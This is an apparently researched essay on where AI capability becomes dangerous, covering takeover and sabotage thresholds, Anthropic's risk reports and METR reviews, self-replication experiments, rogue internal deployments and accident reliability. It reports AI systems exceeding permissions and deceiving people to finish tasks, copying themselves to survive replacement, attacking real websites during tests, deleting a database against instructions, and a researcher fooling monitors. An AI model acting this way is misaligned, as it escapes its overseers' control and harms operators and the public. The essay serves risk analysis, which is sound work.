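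Anthropic's other stand-in concerns models that work inside powerful organisations. A model with a great deal of access could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The February report calls this "sabotage" and the August report calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic gives priority to versions that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, such as from 4% to 6%. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took up the related question of whether agents inside AI companies could set up unauthorised deployments.

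A system could do this kind of damage without itself having any chance of taking over, so a threshold for sabotage should lie below the takeover edge. The threshold for automated research probably does too. That is desirable in an early warning, but a model can cross either threshold and still be unable to take over. A developer that measured only research could also make the opposite error and miss a system that is mediocre at research but superb at hacking or persuasion. Models trained on many tasks are less likely to have such uneven abilities, though nobody has shown how much less likely.

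### Why takeover usually comes after misuse

Misuse can succeed if any one of many attempts works, but a takeover attempt has to get past every line of defence. Suppose a model gives its user a 5% chance of getting past one line. If 50 malicious people each try this once, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%. If a takeover requires getting past five lines, each with the same independent 5% chance, it succeeds about three times in ten million.

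A person misusing a model also brings hands, a bank account and a motive, so the model only has to provide the missing knowledge. A system trying to take over would have to obtain such things for itself or find people willing to help. A company might not notice a single user with a biology question, but governments, armies and rival companies would unite against a visible bid for power.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) noted that the company's scaling policy had so far come into force mainly because of high-stakes human misuse. The report itself covered misalignment, as practice for obligations that might apply in future. This is weak evidence about takeover, since the company chose both sets of thresholds, but it does show that its models approached the danger of misuse first.

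The distance between the two edges depends on whether defences fail together. Suppose there are five lines of defence and the tolerated chance of takeover is 1%. If the defences fail independently, a system reaches the takeover edge only when it can beat each of them about 40% of the time. If a system that beats one always beats the rest, it reaches the edge when it can beat one of them 1% of the time. Human institutions are probably somewhere in between, because armies and software companies have different weaknesses but many of them use the same software.

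The takeover edge can also fall below the misuse edge. A model that a company runs only for its own staff has few opportunities to help terrorists, so its misuse edge is high. Its takeover edge may be lower than that of a public model, because insiders give it more access and more important work. Anthropic concluded in August that catastrophic harm from misalignment was less likely to come from external use than from internal use. A developer that keeps its strongest model internal therefore reduces the risk of misuse by customers, but may leave most of the takeover risk in place.

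### Could any system able to solve alignment also rebel?

Even a high takeover edge is of little use if AI cannot help with alignment before crossing it. Pessimists who hold the "no sweet spot" view think it cannot. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy. It would also be fast and able to run as many copies, and these abilities together might already be enough to take over the world.

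The pessimists add that the system would come to understand its own motives. Human instructions always contain conflicts and trade-offs, which an AI has to resolve in order to follow them. If it can make sense of competing human values, it can probably make sense of its own. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AI systems want and why. If its goals differed from its developers' goals, it would find out and have a reason not to help them. Some system might in principle be able to solve alignment without being able to rebel or to design a successor that could. But they think the range of such systems is too narrow for developers to build one with present tools.

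The claim about self-knowledge is plausible, but it doesn't affect where the takeover edge lies. Discovering that it is misaligned doesn't make a system better at defeating armies. The discovery does affect whether people can rely on the system's work, but optimists about AI assistance never assumed that misaligned systems would be unaware of their misalignment. They hope to get useful work from such systems anyway, as long as the systems are too weak to rebel successfully.

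The two sides partly agree on the claim about ability. The optimists grant that if people handed all safety research to a group of AI systems, those systems would be able to take over, almost by definition. But they think weaker systems would still be useful, because they could add a huge amount of labour to help align the first systems that people might put in charge of the research. Those first systems would need to be only slightly better than top human experts, and the optimists expect them to be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman system.

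Pessimists argue that the AI helpers would be misaligned because developers who could already give a powerful system the right goals would not need its help to solve alignment. This argument assumes that aligning a modest system is about as hard as aligning a very strong one. If it is easier, developers could align the modest system themselves and use it to help align the strong one.

Whether a weak system is easier to align than a superintelligence depends partly on what counts as aligned. The pessimists mean a system that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after reflection. They think giving even a weak system such goals would take most of the understanding needed to align a superintelligence. The optimists only require a system that robustly pursues its developers' intended aims in practice while it is in charge of the research, including on open-ended tasks that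 are hard to check, and that doesn't scheme against them. Such a system needs some stability under reflection, but not a complete grasp of human values.

The sides also disagree about how much partial progress is worth. The pessimists think a partly aligned system is about as dangerous as an unaligned one once it is capable enough. Some of them also suspect that alignment needs a few breakthroughs of genius, which competent labour might not produce no matter how much of it is available. If alignment is instead mostly a collection of smaller problems, the optimists' plan looks much better. Nobody knows which is true, and the answer may vary between parts of the problem.

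AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. A critic cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) complains that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered that this was ordinary business. Yet outside reviewers think the company's models of July 2026 were too limited for catastrophic misalignment to be likely. Together, these points count against the pessimists' strongest claim, that nothing below the takeover edge is much help. They don't count against the narrower claim that only a system above the edge could solve the whole problem.

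On the invented scale, systems become useful for safety research at 50 and able to take over at 80. If solving the whole of alignment takes a system at 85, no safe system can do it, but systems in the 30-point range between 50 and 80 can still safely give ordinary help. The pessimists and the optimists could both accept those numbers and still disagree about whether that help is enough to make a system at 85 trustworthy.

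### Four ratings for one model

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how the same model can be judged differently under each definition of danger. The company rated the catastrophic risk from its models, the most capable of which was Claude Opus 4.6, under four threat models.

| Threat | Anthropic's view of Opus 4.6 | Main safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Heavy use inside the company; no dangerous coherent goals | Internal monitoring, security controls, alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
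| Automated R&D | Far from fully automating the work | Monitoring of R&D ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | High levels of relevant knowledge | Classifiers, user vetting, protection of model weights | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced teams | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

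Two of these threats have the same rating for different reasons. Opus 4.6 knew a lot about biology, and the risk from known weapons was very low in large part because Anthropic had built strong safeguards around the model. The risk of sabotage was very low mainly because Anthropic did not think the model had dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about its goals. Because such a rating combines ability, intent and safeguards, it can't show by itself which side of an edge the model is on. Removing the classifiers would quickly make the rating for known weapons wrong, but it would have little effect on the rating for automated R&D, which rested on the model's inability to do the work.

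Novel weapons received the highest rating, although Anthropic did not think the model had the necessary ability. The company calls this threat inherently uncertain, and such weapons could do far more harm than COVID-19. So a higher rating can also reflect how little the developer knows.

METR reviewed the February section on automated R&D and agreed that the risk was very low, but thought that the report had not shown this. METR objected mainly to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought that the argument did not account for a large acceleration of AI research before full automation, which could be dangerous too. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted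 it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

### What changed in August

The August report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, which included Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat stronger system that the company uses only internally. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Bowman and colleagues had rated a similar risk as very low but not fully negligible for the models of summer 2025, so this was the first rise in about a year. The rating for automated R&D also went from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, adds that the company's best task-based tests of R&D ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure much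 further progress.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" because it had become less certain of its argument about the risk, not because it had found a model about to take over. Taken at face value, the argument still led to a rating of "very low" for the dangers it covered. The definition of the threat had also narrowed. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work, but the August version leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. The two ratings therefore measure slightly different things, and the rise might have been larger under the old definition.

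Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On a general capability index, it is 1.5 points ahead, a gap Mowshowitz equates with only about a month of progress. On a measure of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The second measure is more relevant to automated research. A developer that relied on the general index might think it had barely moved towards the edge.

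The August argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice if it stopped being true. In 141,006 runs of one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet. Three of those runs led to attacks on real websites, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. As far as anyone knows, the models were not hiding anything, but the episode still reflects poorly on the company's ability to spot problems.

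METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was light and relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

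Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the models are still inside the useful-but-safe range as Carlsmith defines it, where safety does not depend on a system's motives. But that assurance weakens as models become more capable. Good safeguards could keep some of their value as models improve, and so could good motives if anyone could verify them. In METR's view, Anthropic had not yet shown that it could rely on either.

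A second METR review, published in November, makes the margin look thinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because Anthropic meant the threshold to give warning before the danger arrives, but if the models had crossed it, Anthropic missed that warning.

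Outsiders can't easily check how much time remains. Anthropic gave METR a large amount of private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

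## Is the ability to survive and spread without human help the right dividing line?

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is appealing as a dividing line partly because a developer can test whether a system could keep itself running on a rented server, while nobody can test whether it could take over the world. ARA also marks a change that people might not be able to undo. A developer can switch off a dangerous system that runs only on the developer's own computers, but perhaps nobody can switch it off once copies pay for their own computers and make more copies.

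ARC Evals, which later became METR, introduced the term in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Its researchers thought that systems capable of ARA could have far-reaching effects that would be hard to anticipate. They gave language-model agents 12 tasks that tested skills ARA requires, such as installing an open model on a cloud server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They got stuck in loops, made things up and misdiagnosed their own errors.

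### The four parts of ARA

A system capable of ARA has to obtain resources, run copies of itself, adjust to obstacles and keep people from shutting all the copies down. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an ordinary computer worm copies itself very well but can't do paid work, and a good trading program earns money but can't install itself.

The list does not include breaking out of the developer's control. ARC Evals did not require it, and a copy could also get out if a thief stole the weights or the developer published them.

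An ARA threshold must specify where the system starts and what it must achieve. In a tentative proposal from the same period, the system starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and code, and a little money. It passes if it can earn more than it costs to run, buy more computing power with the profit, set up copies with about the same starting resources, and at least plausibly survive people's attempts to shut it down.

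The proposed test is deliberately easier than reality. The system only has to go from one copy to a few, and testers assume that the same methods would work at scale. It has to cope with changes that might happen within a year, such as a website closing or a bank tightening its checks, but not with a world where everyone is on guard against bots. Where a realistic test would be illegal or unsafe, the system gets favourable conditions. A system that fails is therefore probably not capable of ARA, but one that passes might still fail in the real world.

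Earning money has an unusually sharp threshold, where a small gain in earning power can take an AI system from dying out to spreading. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, uses the example of a processor that costs $1 an hour. Suppose a system needs one such processor and setting up a new copy costs $100. If the system earns 95 cents an hour, it eventually runs out of money. If it earns $1.10, it can pay for a second copy after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it earns $2, it needs only 100 hours, or about four days.

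The rate at which people remove copies matters just as much. Suppose the number of copies grows by half each week before anyone removes any. If people then delete 30% of them each week, 1,000 copies become about 2,650 after 20 weeks. If people delete 40%, about 120 are left. So whether a system is capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) depends partly on its deployment environment.

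### What people lose when they can't recall a system

The argument for setting the upper limit at ARA is that mistakes become harder to correct once a model can run itself. A company can filter or withdraw a model on its own servers, but if the model is running itself on thousands of other computers, the company can't fix flaws that people discover later. The risk also becomes hard to bound. A population of agents that captured even a small part of the income from cybercrime or outsourced work could have billions of dollars, and it might spend some of that on becoming better at something more dangerous, such as designing weapons.

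However, open-weight models already cannot be recalled, even those too weak to open an email account. With ARA, a model also keeps running even if no person chooses to run it.

A catastrophe does not require autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A model could coach a novice through making a pathogen without copying itself. A system that runs a company's safety research or a government's weapons could cause a catastrophe from the computers it is already on.

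ARA isn't enough to cause a catastrophe either. Computer worms have spread without human help for decades and done expensive damage without threatening civilisation. A population of agents that did freelance translation and paid its server bills would be impossible to recall, but it might do little harm as long as it did nothing else.

### Did two open models cross the line in 2024?

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI had already crossed the line in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested systems built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. In ten trials with each, they told the system to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device. The Llama system succeeded in five trials and the Qwen system in nine, and neither refused in any trial.

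The researchers gave the systems a lot of help. Each system started in a folder with its own weights and code, on a server with eight powerful processors, and it did not have to earn money, break into anything or hide. It succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. In further demonstrations, a system copied itself before a shutdown, and a copy made another copy, but in both cases a person had set up the instruction to do so.

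Ten trials is also a small sample. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and five in ten with a rate from about 19% to 81%. Some of the failures were basic. In three trials, the Llama system did not find a way to replicate, for example because it did not account for a copy needing a running model of its own. In another, a system ended the attempt by shutting down its own model while trying to fix a technical conflict.

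In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 systems. This time each system had to copy itself to a separate virtual machine. The researchers supplied the login credentials but deliberately left out some of the software the copy needed. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one based on a 14-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with general ability (a correlation of about 0.69).

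The team mainly chose open-weight models because a system built on a closed model can copy its own program but not the model, which stays on the developer's servers. If the developer turned those servers off, both the original and the copy would stop. A closed model can therefore fully replicate only if someone, or the model itself, first obtains the weights, which depends heavily on the developer's security.

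### Why other groups did not declare the line crossed

OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on related tasks in 2024 and early 2025 and reported little risk. Their results conflict with the Fudan results less than they seem to, because Pan and colleagues define self-replication as creating a separate running copy, with the same functions, on a device the system can already access. They treat obtaining resources as a different ability. ARA also requires a system to support itself and plausibly outlast opposition. Neither Fudan study tried to show that a system could do this.

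The Fudan test was harder in one respect, because the systems had to copy both their model and their program, while earlier tests had mostly asked agents to install a small open model such as Mistral 7B. Pan and colleagues also suspect that the companies had not brought out their models' full abilities. They may be right, since Pan's team used a more detailed planning routine and got results from models that rank well below OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI also graded strictly. It reviewed the runs that seemed to pass and rejected them because the agents had left out major parts of the task without saying so.

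The phrase "red line" adds to the confusion. One consensus statement that Pan and colleagues quote would forbid systems able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". In the main trials, a person had told the system to copy itself, so the trials could not show what a system would do without approval. In one scenario in the 2025 study, the researchers left out that instruction. They told a system that a new version would replace it and asked it to keep operating through the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine, which is a little unsettling, though the instruction to keep operating encouraged copying.

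If this kind of copying marked the upper limit, AI passed that limit in about June 2024, the date Pan and colleagues give for the earliest models that could do it. Those models were of little use for safety research, so the range of useful but safe AI would have been empty. More than two years later, anyone can still download them, and they have not caused a catastrophe. This is fairly good evidence that copying alone should not set the limit.

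### Scores on the component skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the skills separately with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Those scores are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

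An average score of 60% can hide stages at which a model usually fails. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it completes all four only 7% of the time.

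AISI's models struggled to copy themselves while much weaker ones managed it at Fudan, probably because the Fudan testers prepared more in advance. Installing a familiar program on a suitable machine is much easier than getting it to run, and keep running, in a less suitable environment.

AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several stages in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being instructed to.

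AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found the risk of self-replication widespread, though heavily dependent on context. It tested 21 agents in imitations of real production systems, without simply ordering them to copy themselves. An agent might copy itself only to keep a service running rather than to escape, but people would still have to find the extra copy.

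### Tests of spreading from machine to machine

In the Fudan studies, the researchers gave the system access to a machine. Palisade Research removed that help in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Each of three open-weight Qwen models could break into a vulnerable server and copy itself there in full. The copies then did the same to new targets. The experiment combined hacking and copying, which earlier work had tested separately, but it doesn't show how many real servers are as easy to break into or how long the copies would last.

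*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports tests at Anthropic on cheap connected devices, such as Android TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach the same level by the end of 2026.

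The tests were simplified in ways that matter. They left out some security steps, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the other. But it installed a much smaller model on them, with 8 billion parameters. If that model can't spread on its own, all further spread has to come from the original GLM-5.2.

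| Test | How the system got a machine | What it copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | It was already running on one | Itself | 50% and 90% of ten trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers supplied credentials | Itself | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
| AISI, summer 2025 | Simplified tasks, such as buying computing power | Separate copying tasks | Two models above 60% across 11 evaluations |
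| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | It broke into a vulnerable server | Itself | All three models succeeded |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | It broke into devices, with some security steps left out | A smaller model | All eight devices in four of five runs |

Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on such devices would be hard to shut down because there is no central point from which to do it. They also expect it might spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would take about two months to become a million, which would give people time to respond if they noticed early.

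### From a loose copy to a catastrophe

METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model explains why AI agents that can copy themselves without human help are a concern. In a passage that Pan and colleagues quote, METR calls the ability to replicate "a likely precursor to significant misalignment risk". Misalignment can do only limited harm as long as people can easily catch and shut down harmful agents, and replication raises that limit.

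A higher limit does not mean the harm will reach it. For a capable model to cause a catastrophe in this way, a copy has to escape its developer's control, get enough resources to spread, survive people's efforts to remove it, and then do something catastrophic. If the yearly chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, were 20%, 50%, 30% and 5%, the risk would be 0.15% a year.

Making the model certain to spread doubles the risk to 0.3%. Publishing the weights, which makes it nearly certain that copies get out, raises the original risk to 0.75%. Making the model ten times as likely to do catastrophic harm once it is established, a 50% chance, raises the original risk to 1.5%, which is above a tolerance of 1%. In this example, that change matters much more than perfecting the model's ability to spread, but tests of ARA measure only the two middle steps.

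ARA may also be a poor dividing line by itself for another reason. Rogue copies would have to compete with AI systems that have legal access to far more computing power, including those that defenders use. To cause a catastrophe despite them, the copies would probably need great skill at something like hacking or weapons design. A developer could test directly for those skills, which would be dangerous even in a model that had never left its servers.

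The best reply is that surviving copies have time to improve. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* concedes that early versions may be clumsy enough for people to stop, though its author is unsure how competently society would respond. The author is much more worried about later systems that can hide and resist shutdown, and puts a 60% probability on such systems setting off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. Copies that earn more and avoid deletion would leave more descendants, so selection would favour self-preservation even if nobody had designed it in.

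This argument works only if the copies differ. Selection has little effect on exact copies of the same weights until the systems retrain themselves, rewrite their own instructions or switch to newer models. Systems that could do this well would be far more worrying than any in the published tests. Meanwhile, legitimate developers would be improving their own models with much more money and computing power, so it isn't clear that the rogue systems would ever catch up.

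The post is more convincing about open-weight models. It argues that the risk is neglected because large developers' tests do nothing about a model that anyone can download, and it calls for a nonproliferation treaty. The 2026 results support the concern, since Palisade's models and GLM-5.2 all have open weights.

### Unauthorised copies inside AI companies

A rogue copy might never leave its developer's data centre. METR studied this possibility in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment covering the month beginning 16 February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

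METR examined whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this lack of robustness means that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

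The evidence about motive was mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. If an agent did start an unauthorised deployment, it might well do so to complete an assigned task.

Monitoring was imperfect too. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and could switch off or trick the monitors then in use without much trouble. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes and brainstorming. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they rely on written reasoning for hard tasks and monitors can read it.

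The pilot had limits as an independent check. Companies could withdraw silently before approving any private information for release, and could redact what they had shared. METR held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, though it still stands by those conclusions. It expected robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

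The agents in METR's assessment would not have needed most of the abilities that make up ARA. The weights and computing power were already inside the company, so the agents did not need to earn money or break into an outside server. A model could fail every money-making task in an ARA test and still start a deployment of this kind. A developer that treated ARA as its only warning sign would miss this danger.

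### How hard would it be to get rid of the system?

METR's description of robustness suggests asking how much effort people would need to remove a system, which is a better question than whether it can replicate. The answer is a matter of degree, and "self-replication" can refer to several degrees. Suppose that, on the invented scale, a system can copy itself to a machine that someone has supplied at level 30, support itself in favourable conditions at 60, and outlast a determined effort to shut it down at 75. If usefulness begins at 50, defining danger as starting at 30 leaves no useful-but-safe range. Defining it as starting at 60 leaves a range of 10 points, and defining it as starting at 75 leaves a range of 25.

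The argument about recall best supports setting the limit at 75, because below that level people can still get rid of the system if they try hard enough. But that level is the hardest to test for, since no laboratory can stage a worldwide effort to shut a system down. Developers can more easily test whether a system can support itself in favourable conditions. Using that ability as the limit would give a warning before people lose control, but it would also rule out 15 points of capability that they could still control. Developers have changed ARA's place in their policies more than once.

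## Do more capable systems cause fewer accidents or worse ones?

Misuse, takeover and autonomous survival all become easier as a system improves. The effect on accidents is less simple, because skill also prevents them. An accident here means harm that no human or AI intended. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. A more capable system would probably make fewer such mistakes on the same work, but people usually give a better system more to do, trust it with more valuable things and check it less.

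### Accident harm as a product of four numbers

The expected harm from accidents in a month is:

Expected harm = tasks × error rate × share of errors missed × average cost of a missed error

A missed error is one that nobody catches before it does damage. The error rate depends mainly on the model. The other three numbers depend largely on how people use it, and they tend to rise as the error rate falls. The figures below are invented.

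| System | Tasks a month | Error rate | Share missed | Average cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 10% | 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Middling | 100,000 | 2% | 20% | $10,000 | $4 million |
| Strong | 1 million | 0.01% | 50% | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Strong, higher stakes | 1 million | 0.01% | 50% | $1 million | $50 million |

The weak system makes 100 errors a month, and people catch 99 of them. The middling system makes a fifth as many errors per task but does 4,000 times as much harm a month, because it handles 100 times as many tasks, people miss 20% of its errors instead of 1%, and each missed error does 10 times as much harm.

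The strong system's error rate is 1/200 of the middling system's. Its extra tasks and weaker checking would together raise the harm 25-fold, so total harm falls to an eighth. But if people also give the strong system work in which a mistake costs $1 million, it does 12.5 times as much harm as the middling one.

Suppose society will tolerate $1 million of accident harm a month. The weak system is then acceptable, the middling one is not, and the strong one is acceptable until people trust it with bigger jobs. On a capability scale from 0 to 100, there might be one safe band below 40 and another from 70 to 85. The upper edge would then be 40, not 85, because its definition requires every lower level to be safe too.

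That is too strict if a developer can move beyond the middling system without using it so widely. Limiting it to 25,000 tasks a month would reduce the harm to $1 million, as would checking its work well enough to miss 5% of its errors instead of 20%. But even a developer that releases nothing has to run each model to test it, and the worst AI accidents and near-accidents of 2026 happened during tests.

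Expected cost also doesn't show how likely a rare disaster is. At the rates in the table, people would miss about 12 errors a year from the weak system, 4,800 from the middling one and 600 from the strong one. Keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1% would mean that no more than about one missed error in 1,200 could be catastrophic for the weak system, one in 480,000 for the middling system and one in 60,000 for the strong one. This assumes errors are independent, but a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, and 50 failures at once could do far more damage than 50 spread over a month.

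### Why people check good systems less

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained how automation can leave operators less prepared for failures. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators to watch the machine and do whatever could not be automated, which is often the hardest part. The operators' attention drifts after about half an hour if almost nothing happens, and they lose skills without practice. When the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual, so operators need more skill than before, even though their skills have faded. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

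Reviewing an AI system's work has the same difficulty. A person who reviews 50 pieces of work a day from the weak system in the table sees about five errors a day. With the strong system, the same person would see one error every 200 working days and would be very unlikely to keep reading all 50 pieces carefully.

People also choose to check less because checking takes time. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models about as capable as its own research scientists would probably routinely do significant technical work with very little human oversight. It described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable but not fully reliable at tasks that take a specialist hours. The model was reliable only at a much smaller set of simpler tasks.

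Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes because a programmer usually reviews the code before it takes effect. When an agent handles customers by itself, no one reviews its actions first. If it succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably otherwise, it may be a good assistant but unfit to work alone.

### Are agents becoming more reliable?

The argument that better systems will have fewer accidents depends on the error rate falling faster than people's trust rises. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In 165 tasks, agents had to search the web and work with files. In another 26, they served airline customers and could issue refunds or change bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats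 and made tools fail at random.

Over those 24 months, the models became substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. One component of reliability was consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If *p* is its success rate on the task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency scores remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

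The results on rule-breaking are more encouraging, since the newest models broke rules, such as those on checking a customer's identity, much less often. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. The study's safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, which roughly correspond to the error rate and the cost in the accident formula. Rabanser and colleagues left this score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the rest.

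They also asked the agents how confident they were. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on the general tasks they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. That ability affects how many errors a reviewer can catch. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 100. If the wrong answers are all among the 100 least confident, the reviewer can catch every one. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the reviewer will catch about two and miss 90% of the errors.

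The study covers two narrow sets of tasks, and an AI judge decided which actions broke the rules. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are less capable than the best models of late 2026. The study is decent evidence that more accurate models aren't automatically more reliable, but we can't use it to estimate the error rate of a current system on dangerous work.

The kind of error matters too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into two parts:

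Error = bias² + variance

A model's error is bias when it gives the same wrong answer every time someone asks a question, and variance when its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers liken bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal and variance to the unpredictable failures behind industrial accidents. They generally took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

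The share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that future systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

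Scattered errors are easier to reduce. If three independent runs each have a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one of two answers, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A vote can't correct an error that every run makes, or undo an action that one run has already taken, such as deleting a database. The models in the study are also weak by late-2026 standards, and most of the questions had known answers. In the summer of 2026, much stronger agents did harm while working towards a single goal for hours or days, which looks less like scattered error.

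### How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into its servers while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

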